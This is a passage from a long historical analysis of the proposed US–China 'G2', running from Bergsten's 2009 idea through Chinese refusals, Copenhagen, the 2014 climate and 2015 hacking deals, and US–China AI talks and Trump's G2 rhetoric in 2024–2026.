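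Scissors made a similar case with economic evidence in April 2009, calling the pair "closer to a G-0". China had stopped letting the renminbi rise against the dollar while its trade surplus with the United States stayed above $20 billion a month. It had also just blocked Coca-Cola from buying a Chinese juice company. He also blamed Washington for turning away Chinese investors and for running budget deficits that threatened the value of China's dollar assets.

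Scissors also expected China's stimulus to make matters worse because the money reached the economy mainly through bank loans to companies, which would build more factories and have to export what Chinese consumers did not buy. He was right about the lending, which left local governments with heavy debts. But China's current account surplus, a broad measure of its earnings from abroad minus its payments, fell from over 10% of GDP in 2007 to under 3% by 2012, according to Bergsten's figures. The construction boom used up much of the extra output at home.

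Later in 2009, Bergsten replied in *Foreign Affairs* that Economy and Segal had misunderstood his proposal, which was for the two countries to consult before wider negotiations. It would not replace the G20, the IMF or the World Trade Organization, and Europe, Japan and others would still have to join the formal agreements. He rejected their advice to begin with the allies, arguing that China would think Washington was trying to surround it and that the allies would refuse to take part. He also pointed out that they wanted a single high-level negotiation with China, which was close to the annual summits he recommended.

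Bergsten's main argument was that no recovery, trade deal or climate agreement was possible unless both countries supported it. That was largely true, but it shows only that each could block the others. It does not show that the two could agree, which Economy and Segal doubted, or that other countries would accept their terms. The renminbi's movements give some support to those doubts. It rose from July 2005, before the proposals were well known, then stayed flat against the dollar from mid-2008 to June 2010, when people discussed the G2 most. Bergsten later credited the official dialogue with helping to restart the rise, but conceded that China first had to see a higher currency as in its own interest.

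Bergsten gave a better answer to the charge of condominium when he later told the Senate that the G2 should be "completely informal and indeed unannounced". Bull's warning against spelling out a special position supports this. But Bergsten was recommending an unannounced arrangement in one of the most widely read foreign policy journals, and by 2009 newspapers in both countries were discussing it by name.

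Publicity made the idea harder to defend in Congress as well. On 10 September 2009, Bergsten told a House subcommittee that the new dialogue was helping to create an informal G2 that would "supplement, not supplant" existing groups, according to the summary of his testimony in *The United States–China Economic Relationship and the Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (Bergsten 2009). The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *U.S.–China Relations* (2009) records that Dana Rohrabacher, the senior Republican present, called China's rulers gangsters in his opening statement and said they did not deserve the respect due to democracies. He also said that trade with China had cost Americans millions of manufacturing jobs. Such members would have had to accept China as an equal partner in a G2 before it had changed any of the conduct they complained about.

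Kissinger wanted close cooperation with China but thought a tacit two-country governing body was in nobody's interest, because countries that felt excluded "might drift into rigid nationalism". Japan and America's European allies were among the governments worried about being left out.

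## Why the G2 stalled, 2009–2010

The Chinese government rejected the G2 while American writers were still debating it. Premier Wen Jiabao turned it down twice in 2009, in front of European leaders in May and to President Obama in November. By the end of 2010 the two countries had quarrelled over Taiwan, Google and the South China Sea, and the proposal had few defenders left.

### Wen's two refusals

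In Prague for a summit with the European Union on 20 May 2009, Wen told reporters that it was "baseless and wrong" to think China and the United States would manage world affairs alone. According to China Daily's *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future* (2009), he added that neither a couple of countries nor a group of big powers could resolve all global issues, which ruled out a concert of big powers as well as a US–China condominium.

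Wen had reason to please his European hosts. China had called off the previous summit, due in December 2008, because the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, planned to meet the Dalai Lama. Wen told the Europeans that he was spending twenty hours on a plane to be there and that the EU was China's largest trading partner (Wen, 2009, *Remarks by Premier Wen Jiabao At Joint Press Conference with EU Leaders*). He could hardly have announced joint leadership with Washington at the same event. But he gave much the same answer when he hosted Obama in Beijing on 18 November, so courtesy to Europe cannot be the whole explanation.

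Wen gave Obama three reasons for rejecting the G2 (China Daily, *Wen*, 2009). He said that China was still a developing country and far from modern, that it had an independent foreign policy and would not align with any country or bloc, and that all nations should decide global issues, not one or two. He also said that cooperation between China and the United States could play a unique role in building a new international order. He was therefore refusing the G2 title and much of the burden that came with it, while remaining open to cooperation with the United States.

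Each government had a more concrete request that week. Wen asked Washington to relax its limits on high-technology exports to China, and Obama said he was willing to take measures. Obama wanted a stronger renminbi and brought up the currency with both Wen and President Hu Jintao, but neither Chinese leader mentioned it in public afterwards, according to Stabroek News' *China’s Wen seeks to reassure Obama on trade* (2009). The monthly American trade deficit with China had just reached $22.1 billion, the highest since November 2008.

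### The Chinese debate

Chinese scholars had been making similar arguments for months. Some thought a G2 would impose duties on China too early. Jian (2009), who taught at Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out in *China says 'no thanks' to G-2* that the World Bank ranked China 104th in output per head. Jian expected a G2 to demand larger contributions to the world economy than China could afford. Parello-Plesner (2009), a Danish government adviser on Asia, reported the same worry in *The G-2*. He had discussed the idea with Chinese officials, think-tank experts and academics, and none of them was enthusiastic.

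Richard Bush, a China specialist at Brookings, linked China's caution to a Chinese foreign policy guideline that told officials to stay humble and avoid taking the lead while still accomplishing something. In 2011 he judged that restraint still outweighed activism, partly because Chinese leaders feared attempting too much abroad, failing and losing face.

Other Chinese commentators suspected a trap. Godement's *No Rush into Marriage*, a digest of Chinese commentary from June 2009, includes an article by Sun Zhe, Zhao Kejin and Li Wei of Tsinghua University warning that Washington would offer the prospect of jointly managing world affairs to win concessions on the dollar, intellectual property and human rights. In Global Issues' *Postscript to Obama Visit*, Shi Yinhong of Renmin University called the G2 an American strategy for getting China to handle financial and security issues the American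 way, and the economist Wang Jian thought Washington was seeking closer ties with China to protect the dollar from the euro. These suspicions had some basis, since the published proposals had offered China mostly status.

Chinese doctrine was also an obstacle. Chinese governments had long said they wanted a world with several centres of power, and Deng Xiaoping had promised the UN in 1974 that China would never seek to be a superpower. Jian doubted that the United States had any authority to appoint a partner in running the world, and thought most countries would reject a G2 if they could vote on it. He feared a G2 would bring China the kind of hostility the United States had drawn by invading Iraq.

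Not everyone in China was opposed. Wu Xinbo, also of Fudan, wanted new rules for the relationship and thought they could serve as a model for other countries. Wu Hongying, who ran the Latin America bureau of a government-linked institute in Beijing, went further and proposed what amounted to a G2 for Latin America. The plan asked Washington to share a region it had long treated as its own. The two powers would regulate their competition for the region's resources and might confer on how to keep the peace between Colombia and Venezuela. Wu Hongying also suggested a three-way forum to reassure Latin American governments, which felt excluded from the existing US–China talks about them.

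Jean-François Di Meglio, of the Asia Centre in Paris, offered a more cynical reading in AFP's *China wary of 'G2' with US* (2009). He thought China might be moving closer to a G2 but did not want this to show, because it would bring too many responsibilities. The joint statement that Obama and Hu issued on 17 November, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Statement* (2009), partly fits his description. The two presidents took common positions on Iran, North Korea, nuclear testing, climate change and South Asia, which suggests some willingness to lead together. But they also called the G20 the premier forum for international economic cooperation, and few of their promises committed either country to act by a set date.

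### Europe, Japan and India

On the eve of the Prague summit, the British foreign secretary, David Miliband, predicted that China would become one of two "powers that count" and said it was up to Europe to turn the G2 into a G3. He did not object to a small group of leading powers as long as Europe belonged to it. Parello-Plesner made the more practical objection that the United States would be trading reliable help for doubtful help, since European soldiers were fighting beside Americans in Afghanistan and Chinese soldiers were not.

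Japan had more to lose, since it depended on American protection and China was about to overtake it as the world's second-largest economy. Many Japanese remembered 1998, when President Clinton spent nine days in China without stopping in Tokyo. In April 2009 Dennis Wilder, who had worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, urged Obama to tell the world that he had no intention of forming an exclusive G2. *How a “G-2” Would Hurt* (Wilder 2009) warned that the United States would otherwise "pay a heavy price" with old friends. The administration was already taking care not to slight Japan. The Japanese prime minister was the first foreign leader Obama received at the White House, Hillary Clinton made Tokyo her first stop abroad as secretary of state, and Obama visited Tokyo before Beijing that November.

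In July 2009 Obama called the relationship with China "as important as any bilateral relationship in the world". Richard Bush noted that Obama could have said "the most important", and that the phrase he chose left room for the alliance with Japan. Bush was writing for a Japanese journal, so he had some reason to emphasize this, but Obama's wording supports his reading.

India objected to the joint statement in which Obama and Hu supported better relations between India and Pakistan and said they were ready to work together on peace and stability in South Asia. Indian readers thought this gave a role in the dispute to China, which was Pakistan's main arms supplier and had its own border dispute with India. The Indian government replied the next day that "a third country role cannot be envisaged nor is it necessary". Business Standard's *India rules out third party role in Indo-Pak ties* reports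 that the American ambassador tried to present the passage favorably, and according to NDTV, Washington issued a clarification. A Deccan Herald editorial recalled that an American and a Chinese president had last mentioned India together in 1998, after it tested nuclear weapons, and complained that this time there was no specific reason to do so.

When Prime Minister Manmohan Singh made a state visit to Washington a week later, the administration assured India that it saw no role for any third country in talks between India and Pakistan, as the foreign minister told parliament in Lok Sabha's *Sino-US Joint Statement* (2009). In December Wen told Singh that the passage was not aimed at India, according to Dixit's *US-China joint statement didn't target India* (2009). Within about a month, India had got both signatories to play down the passage. They gave up little, because they had no joint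 plan for South Asia. The episode supports Bull's warning about antagonism, because the agreement offended India by naming it, even though it asked nothing of India.

### Copenhagen and the states outside the room

The UN climate conference in Copenhagen, from 7 to 19 December 2009, was a harder test because decisions there needed the consent of other states, and the UN climate convention had 194 parties. In their joint statement, Obama and Hu had already sketched an outcome in which developed countries would accept targets for cutting emissions, developing countries would take actions suited to their circumstances, poor countries would get more money, and there would be "full transparency" about what everyone was doing. The agreement that emerged followed this outline closely.

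The Danish hosts made the task harder. In the first week The Guardian published a leaked Danish draft, and on 16 December the hosts announced they would present their own texts. Many developing countries insisted on using the drafts that all the parties had worked on for two years, and the dispute used up a day of negotiating time.

On 17 and 18 December the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gathered a smaller group of leaders, from about 25 to 30 countries depending on the account, to write a political agreement. The group included the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Russia, Japan and several European states, but also Grenada, Lesotho and the Maldives (Rajamani 2010, *The Making and Unmaking of the Copenhagen Accord*). Rajamani, an Indian legal scholar, explains that such groups usually draw their legitimacy from including each negotiating bloc. The Danes left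 out the Bolivarian Alliance, a group of left-wing Latin American governments, presumably because its members' positions were too far from the others' for a deal to be possible. She calls the omission a "misjudged risk".

Even fewer countries took part in the final bargain at Copenhagen. Khor reports in *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord* that the talks were close to collapse when Obama walked in on a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The five worked out how other countries could check what developing countries were doing about their emissions. The compromise, "international consultations and analysis", was reportedly between the United States and China. An account in the New York Review of Books points out that no European leader was present, so Europe's fear of being sidelined had come true on a subject where it had tried hardest to lead.

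But this was not a G2 either, because Wen bargained with Obama alongside three other large developing countries, including India. Wen had kept to his rule against aligning with a single power. India evidently found it easier to side with China against the United States than to be the subject of a joint US–China statement.

Obama announced a deal to American journalists and flew home, and many delegates first learned of the deal from the internet. At 3 a.m. on 19 December Rasmussen presented the three-page Copenhagen Accord to the full conference and gave delegates an hour to read it. Venezuela's delegate, Claudia Salerno, banged her country's name plate on the table until she cut her hand. Tuvalu's delegate said his country's future was not for sale. The *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which publishes daily records of UN environmental talks, describes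 the rest of the night.

| Position on the accord | Governments |
|---|---|
| Rejected it | Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela |
| Wanted the conference to adopt it | The EU, the United States, Japan, Russia, the African Union, and the main groups of small islands and least developed countries |
| Helped to write it but did not urge adoption | China, India |

The critics were therefore a small minority, and they did not speak for poor countries in general. Grenada, speaking for the small islands, called the drafting sincere and legitimate, and the Maldives begged the others not to abandon the document. Rajamani lists Sudan as a participant, but its delegate condemned the document and compared the document's values to those behind the Holocaust, which lost him sympathy.

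Six objections were enough to block adoption of the accord because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule and so decided by consensus. On the opening day, Papua New Guinea had proposed deciding by a two-thirds majority, without success. Under that rule, with all 194 parties voting, 65 opponents would have been needed to defeat the accord. Britain and Slovenia suggested adopting it with the objectors' names in a footnote, but others replied that the procedure did not allow this. The lack of a two-thirds rule helped the small states in Copenhagen, whereas at San Francisco in 1945 such a rule had helped the great powers defeat the small states' amendments.

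At 10:35 a.m. a vice-president of the conference proposed that it "take note" of the Copenhagen Accord, and nobody objected. Delegates then argued for hours about what they had done. Khor explains that in UN usage the phrase means neither approval nor disapproval, and that it created no obligation to carry out the accord. According to Dialogue Earth's *China has bought some time but legality will be strengthened*, a senior UN official told reporters that the phrase was equivalent to "accept". Developed countries tried to treat the accord as an agreement among those who chose to join, which Raman criticized in *Attempts to make Copenhagen Accord a 'plurilateral agreement'*. The convention's secretariat settled the legal point in January 2010 by telling governments that the accord's provisions had no standing in the UN process. A commentary by the American Society of International Law noted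 that the drafters had written only a political document.

The Chinese delegate told the Copenhagen conference that he was unsure what it meant to associate with a text that "a very small group" had negotiated, although China's premier had been in that group. China and India submitted their climate plans in January 2010 without mentioning the Copenhagen Accord, and agreed to be listed as supporters only in March, when the list already had more than 100 names.

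The excluded states' power came entirely from the consensus rule. It let them keep the accord out of UN law for a year and leave its promises of money, $30 billion by 2012 and $100 billion a year by 2020, uncertain. They could not stop other governments from making pledges, which needed nobody's permission. Unlike the outsiders in the invented example, they also could not wreck the agreement by doing what it discouraged, because the six produced only about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide.

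The consensus rule protected opponents of the Copenhagen Accord less in 2010 than it had in 2009. In April 2010 the United States withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador, which had opposed the accord. That December, in Cancún, Mexico ran a more open negotiation than Copenhagen's, and the conference turned most of the accord into a formal decision. Bolivia alone objected, and the Mexican foreign minister ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto.

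### How little Washington wanted it

The idea never had much official support in the United States. Godement noted in June 2009 that nobody in the Obama administration had used the term, and Bush recalled that the proposal "sank like a stone in Washington". He said the government preferred a "G-Several", in which different groups of capable states worked on different problems. Six governments negotiated over North Korea, a different group of six negotiated over Iran's nuclear programme, and the G20 handled the world economy. Japan and the EU had already shown that they would share the work, and an exclusive arrangement with China would have given up their help.

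Washington did set up the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting that first convened in July 2009. Smith and Rediker (2009), in *Who Needs a 'G-2'?*, thought it might make a G2 unnecessary. Smith had helped manage the Treasury under Henry Paulson, who started the dialogue's predecessor in 2006. The earlier dialogue had one leader on each side, but the new one had two, apparently because Obama did not want to choose between his secretaries of state and the treasury. Smith and Rediker worried that this separated strategy from economics and doubled the chance of mixed messages.

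The administration's one attempt at a broader formula also failed. In September 2009 James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, proposed "strategic reassurance", under which the United States and its allies would make clear that they welcomed China's rise, and China would reassure other countries that its rise would not harm their security. This required China to satisfy third states as well as Washington. Critics on the right warned that the bargain would only make American allies nervous. The White House never adopted the phrase, and Obama and Hu used "strategic trust" in their joint statement instead.

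Congress had been angry about China's currency policy for years. In January 2009, before the Senate confirmed him as treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner told senators that Obama believed China was manipulating the renminbi. Once in office, he declined to say so in the Treasury's official reports. Doing so could have led to formal negotiations and strained relations. In September, Obama put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres after a petition from the steelworkers' union. In March 2010, 130 members of the House of Representatives signed a letter demanding that the administration act against the undervalued currency.

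Wen answered the critics the same month at his annual press conference, recorded in *温家宝总理答中外记者问* (2010). He said the renminbi had risen 21% against the dollar since 2005. It had also held steady while other currencies fell in the worst months of the crisis, which raised its real value against the currencies of China's trading partners by 14.5%. China's trade surplus had shrunk by $102 billion in 2009. Wen presented a stable renminbi as something China supplied to the world, while American legislators saw it as a subsidy to Chinese exporters.

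The renminbi resumed its rise in June but had gained only about 2% by the end of September, when the House voted 348 to 79 for a bill allowing duties against undervalued currencies. The Senate did not take it up. An informal G2 needed no vote in Congress, but majorities that large limited what Obama could offer China in return for its help.

### The quarrels of 2010

Disputes began within two months of the presidents' November 2009 joint statement. On 12 January 2010 Google reported an attack on its systems from China and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and in March it moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong. On 29 January the administration notified Congress of a $6.4 billion arms sale to Taiwan. In the joint statement, the presidents had agreed that respecting each other's "core interests" was extremely important, and Beijing considered Taiwan the foremost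 of its own. China suspended military exchanges, and in June it turned down a visit by the American defence secretary promised in the statement. Obama received the Dalai Lama in February, having put off the meeting until after his Beijing trip.

In July 2010 Hillary Clinton told a meeting of Asian foreign ministers in Hanoi that the United States had a national interest in freedom of navigation in the South China Sea, where China and several neighbours claim the same islands. Eleven other governments also raised the subject. The Chinese foreign minister told them that China was a big country and they were small ones. In September Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim, and Washington confirmed that its defence treaty with Japan covered them. Traders then reported a halt in Chinese shipments to Japan of rare earths, metals that electronics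 makers need. Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

Bush argued that the United States became involved in the regional disputes mainly because it was the ally or partner of the countries China had offended. Many Chinese commentators, though, saw the episodes as an American plot to contain their country. Third states thus did far more to separate the two powers than they had done by complaining about the G2. A government that wanted American help against China had only to ask, and each request Washington granted made joint leadership less believable. A commentary from London in Project Syndicate asked whether readers even remembered the G2 and blamed China's recent behaviour for making it implausible.

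### Which explanation fits

Wen's refusals came before the 2010 disputes, so the disputes cannot explain them, but they do explain why nobody revived the idea soon afterwards. American reluctance came earlier and is easy to underrate, because Wen's refusals make it look as if the United States had offered a G2, when no American official had. Governments usually have no need to reject proposals from retired advisers and think tanks. Wen did so twice, which suggests that he was speaking partly to Europeans, Russians and developing countries who feared that the offer was real.

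Bush attributed the stall mainly to the two powers themselves. He argued that China was not ready for the duties and doubted that cooperation would serve its interests, while the United States did not want to lose its other partners. The currency dispute supports him because outside resistance did not hold China back. No third state could veto a change in the renminbi, and Europe and several Asian governments wanted it to rise. At Copenhagen, the two powers reached a compromise, but other states denied it legal force. Third-state resistance therefore mattered where the rules required other states' consent, but it probably did not prevent a G2. The expectation of resistance may have mattered more, since Wilder and Jian both advised their governments against the idea partly because other countries would resent it.

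Chinese records from the spring of 2009 would show whether officials worried most about the burdens, an American trap or the reaction abroad. American records would show whether anyone in the White House drafted an offer and dropped it after complaints from Tokyo or Delhi. Until historians can read them, China's later conduct is the best evidence. If poverty was China's real objection, that objection should have faded as the country grew richer. In Project Syndicate's *What China Wants in 2012* (2012), a commentator in Beijing still rejected a G2, two years after China's economy overtook Japan's, because it conflicted with an independent foreign policy and with the spread of power among more countries. But in 2014 the two governments announced their climate targets together, which suggests that Beijing would act jointly with Washington when it had helped to set the terms and nobody called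 the arrangement a G2.

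## China's counter-proposal and the deals on climate and hacking, 2012–2016

While Chinese officials were refusing the G2, they were also developing their own formula, the "new type of great power relations". Xi Jinping tried for two years to get President Obama to adopt it, but failed. Over the same period the two governments made two narrower deals, on greenhouse gases and commercial hacking, and few other countries objected to either.

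### Xi's three points

Dai Bingguo, a senior Chinese foreign policy official, used the phrase "new type of great power relations" at the US–China dialogue in May 2010, and Xi Jinping took it up when he visited Washington as vice-president in February 2012. In June 2013, within three months of becoming president, Xi explained the idea to Obama during about eight hours of talks at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Brookings' *Chinese Enthusiasm and American Cynicism Over the "New Type of Great Power Relations"* lists its three points as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and mutually beneficial cooperation.

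Americans could easily accept the promise to avoid conflict. It was a response to a common theory that a rising power and an established one usually end up at war. G2 advocates had also hoped to prevent such a war, and had expected the two countries to build trust by working on shared problems. Xi also asked each side to view the other's intentions objectively.

The main difference was over respect, by which Xi meant respect for each country's "core interests". For China, these started with Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Obama and Hu had used the phrase in their 2009 statement, but the American side insisted on leaving it out of the next one, in January 2011. The Asan Forum's *Where Does Japan Fit in China's "New Type of Great Power Relations?"* shows that the idea could extend to China's dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. In September 2012 Xi described the new relationship to the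 American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, and then asked the United States to stay out of that dispute. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called respect for core interests the "crux" of the concept. Bergsten's G2 had offered China status in exchange for new duties, with no commitment to respect core interests.

The American proposals had named burdens for China to take on, such as a higher renminbi, more open markets and help with Iran. At Sunnylands Xi listed trade, energy, the environment and military exchanges as areas for cooperation, but set no targets for any of them. Some Chinese scholars were more ambitious. *Modeling a "New Type of Great Power Relations"*, written by a Chinese author for the Asan Forum, describes a plan in which the two countries would eventually provide public goods together and rebuild the international system. Zoellick's 2005 offer was for China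 to join the existing system, whereas under this plan the United States would join China in changing it.

Zeng and Breslin (2016), in *China's 'new type of Great Power relations'*, analysed 141 Chinese articles with the quoted phrase in their titles. They found that mainstream opinion had moved from rejecting a G2 in 2009 to wanting a "G2 with Chinese characteristics". Most of the articles described China as both a great power and a rising power, which lowered expectations of what it should do about global problems. China could thus claim a great power's standing and a developing country's exemptions.

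The Asan Forum's *New Model of Great Power Relations*, an American assessment from mid-2013, concluded that Xi wanted a condominium in Asia in which each power could in effect veto the other's major actions. Like a Security Council with two members, such an arrangement could have blocked actions but rarely taken them. Xi said nothing so explicit at Sunnylands, though he repeated that the Pacific was large enough for both countries.

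Obama told reporters there that a successful China could work with the United States as "equal partners" on problems no country could solve alone, such as climate change (White House, *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi Jinping*). This resembled the earlier G2 proposal. Obama was offering China a share of the work, while Xi was asking for recognition and more room to act in Asia, and neither accepted the other's version.

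### How Washington dropped the phrase

American officials used similar words at first. In March 2013 Tom Donilon, Obama's national security adviser, called for a new model of relations "between an existing power and an emerging one", as China Daily's *China remains pillar of US policy on Asia* (2013) reported. A Japanese analyst, Ohara (2013), noted in *Japan in the New Era of US-China Relations* that Obama also spoke of a "new type" and a "new level", apparently so that "new model" would carry no specific meaning. On 20 November Donilon's successor, Susan Rice, said that Washington wanted to "operationalise" the new model. Her definition, as reported in Business Standard's *US seeks a new model of relations with China*, covered managing competition and cooperating where interests converged, but left out core interests.

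Three days later China declared an air defence identification zone over part of the East China Sea, including the Senkakus, and expected foreign aircraft to identify themselves there. Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's former national security adviser, had promoted the new model in a speech in Beijing a month before. Hadley (2014), in *Asia Pacific Major Power Relations and Regional Security*, told another Beijing audience that he had become less optimistic. He mentioned the zone, which China had announced with 30 minutes' notice, an oil rig in waters disputed with Vietnam, and coast guard ships that had blocked supplies to Philippine soldiers. He acknowledged that China also had complaints, including that the United States emboldened China's neighbours.

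Japan had the most to fear from the formula. It had bought three of the Senkakus from their private owner in September 2012, and Chinese ships and aircraft had entered the area more often since. Yet the study of Japan's place in the concept found that only eight of 326 Chinese journal articles on the subject mentioned Japan. The Philippines and Vietnam worried that a closer US–China partnership would encourage Chinese expansion. These objections were more concrete than the complaints of 2009 because they concerned territory, not only a say in decisions. In April 2014 Obama became the first American president to say publicly that the defence treaty with Japan covered the Senkakus, the opposite of what Xi had asked of Panetta.

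By October 2014 critics in the United States were calling the phrase a trap. Erickson and Liff (2014), in *Not-So-Empty Talk*, objected that it gave China great-power status unconditionally, and urged Obama to offer that status only in return for good conduct. Obama did not use the phrase when he visited Beijing in November, but China's state news agency still reported that he was willing to lift the new type of relationship to a higher level.

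### The climate announcement of 2014

On that visit, on 12 November, the two presidents announced climate targets that their officials had negotiated in private for months. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, the United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, or earlier if possible. China would also get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. It did not say how high its emissions peak would be.

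Obama needed a Chinese promise on climate for domestic reasons. In 1997 the Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and opponents of American emissions cuts had used China as their main argument ever since. China wanted to reduce its air pollution and to avoid being blamed again, as it had been after Copenhagen.

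The announcement also prepared for the UN conference due in Paris a year later. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the presidents said they would work with other countries towards an outcome with legal force "applicable to all Parties". Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had to cut emissions. IISD (2014), an institute that follows UN environmental talks, noted the two countries' compromise on this, which kept the principle that countries have different responsibilities but added that it should take account of differing national circumstances. The Paris Agreement uses almost the same words.

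At Warsaw in 2013, the parties to the UN climate convention had already invited every country to prepare its own pledge, so the United States and China did not invent the rest of the design. Their 2014 deal showed that the largest emitters would use this system, and more than 180 countries had submitted pledges by the time the Paris conference ended in December 2015. French diplomacy and pressure from the EU and small island states also mattered, so the deal deserves only part of the credit.

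Under the Paris Agreement, each party writes its own target and must submit a new one every five years. Other parties may review its progress but cannot punish it for falling short. India could therefore decline to name a year when its emissions would peak, although China had named one, and instead promise to cut emissions per unit of output by 33–35% from 2005 levels by 2030. Nicaragua, one of the six governments that had rejected the Copenhagen Accord, objected to the Paris Agreement too, but the French chairman had already declared it adopted. Nicaragua joined in 2017.

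The Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. The United States and China, which together produced 38%, joined on the same day in September 2016. The agreement came into force on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

### The hacking agreement of 2015

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial espionage. By September 2015 the administration was preparing sanctions, and China sent a senior security official to Washington to settle the matter before Xi's state visit. On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial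 advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to set up a regular high-level dialogue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*.

The promise did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had blamed on China that summer. When Obama announced it, he said the United States did not hack for commercial gain, so by his account only China had to change its behaviour. In return, China avoided sanctions.

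The best public measurements came from the American security company FireEye. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company thought were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

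But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had overseen the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, emphasised the indictment of the five officers. The decline started within weeks of the charges, but that timing also fits Xi's reorganisation of military hacking and his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain. FireEye credited all of these, along with the publicity that companies like itself had given to Chinese operations, and its data cannot separate their effects. The company could count only the intrusions it detected, so better concealment would also have lowered the total.

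The hacking also continued. Thirteen of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016, and in the last two months of that period three of them entered the networks of four semiconductor-related firms. FireEye did not see them take data from those firms. In November 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official said China was violating the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency. China denied the accusation. Some analysts think commercial hacking had moved from the army to the ministry, whose hackers were harder to catch. The agreement probably helped keep intrusions low for a year or two, but nobody has shown how much it helped.

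### Why other states went along

Neither deal drew the protests that the G2 had. Each covered a single subject, and the two governments made promises only about their own conduct. The Copenhagen Accord had also covered a single subject, but it failed because a small group had written a text for everyone. In 2014 the United States and China instead took their targets to a conference where other countries could choose their own. The hacking promise spread in a similar way. Britain obtained the same promise from Xi in October 2015, and the G20 leaders endorsed the rule in November.

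Outsiders also had little reason or ability to undo the deals. No third state could break a promise between two governments not to steal from each other's companies. A country that kept burning coal would make the climate worse, but unlike the outsiders in the invented example, it would not overtake the United States and China by doing so.

American politics did more damage. Mitch McConnell, who was about to lead the Senate's new Republican majority, called the climate targets an "unrealistic plan" on the day of the announcement (Chicago Sun-Times, *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014)). Obama never asked the Senate to approve them. At Paris the American delegation insisted that the final text say developed countries "should", not "shall", set targets for their whole economies, because a binding duty might have required a Senate vote. Obama relied on regulations instead, but in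 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the main one, which limited emissions from power plants.

Avoiding the Senate enlarged Obama's win-set, in Putnam's terms, but it also let any later president abandon the agreement alone. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. China stayed in both times, and no other country followed the first American withdrawal. American emissions in 2025 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, so the country missed the target Obama had announced in Beijing.

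The hacking agreement faced no comparable opposition in Congress, where almost everyone wanted China to stop stealing. It was weak because China's restraint depended partly on the threat of sanctions and on hopes of a better relationship. Both became much weaker incentives once Washington began penalizing China for many other reasons.

Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China as trying to change the international order against American interests, and his administration began imposing large tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Biden kept most of the tariffs and in October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, noted that American scholars mostly blamed Beijing's conduct for the deterioration in relations, while Chinese scholars tended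 to blame Trump. Chinese state television was still repeating Xi's formula in October 2019 (CGTN, 2019), but in 2026 Xi spoke of strategic stability instead. Shi, in *In a world on the edge of a new cold war*, a column published in Hong Kong in November 2022, argued that China had missed an opportunity when it turned down the G2.

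## The return of the G2 and the US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

A year after Shi's column appeared, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI at their November 2023 summit near San Francisco. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls that round "in-depth, professional, and constructive". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, says it made no meaningful progress. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Washington refused to loosen its chip controls in exchange for promises about safety.

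Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they both affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up little by agreeing, since it had already published the same policy in 2022, and neither side could check the other's compliance. Trump returned to office two months later, and the two governments never put a second round of AI talks on the agenda.

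### Trump's G2 and Beijing's reply

Shortly before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump posted on social media that "the G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" (quoted in Al Majalla's *Trump's bipolar vision misreads a multipolar world*). An American president was now using a term that only retired advisers and think tanks had used in 2009.

Trump used "G2" in a different sense from Bergsten. In *"Trump-Style G2" Will Transform the International Order and U.S.-China Relations*, Kwan contrasts the older idea of joint government by rules with a new one built on deals and separate spheres of influence. Al Majalla doubts that Trump wanted to share power at all, and points to his boycott of the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. If Kwan is right, Trump's G2 is not a condominium in the strict sense.

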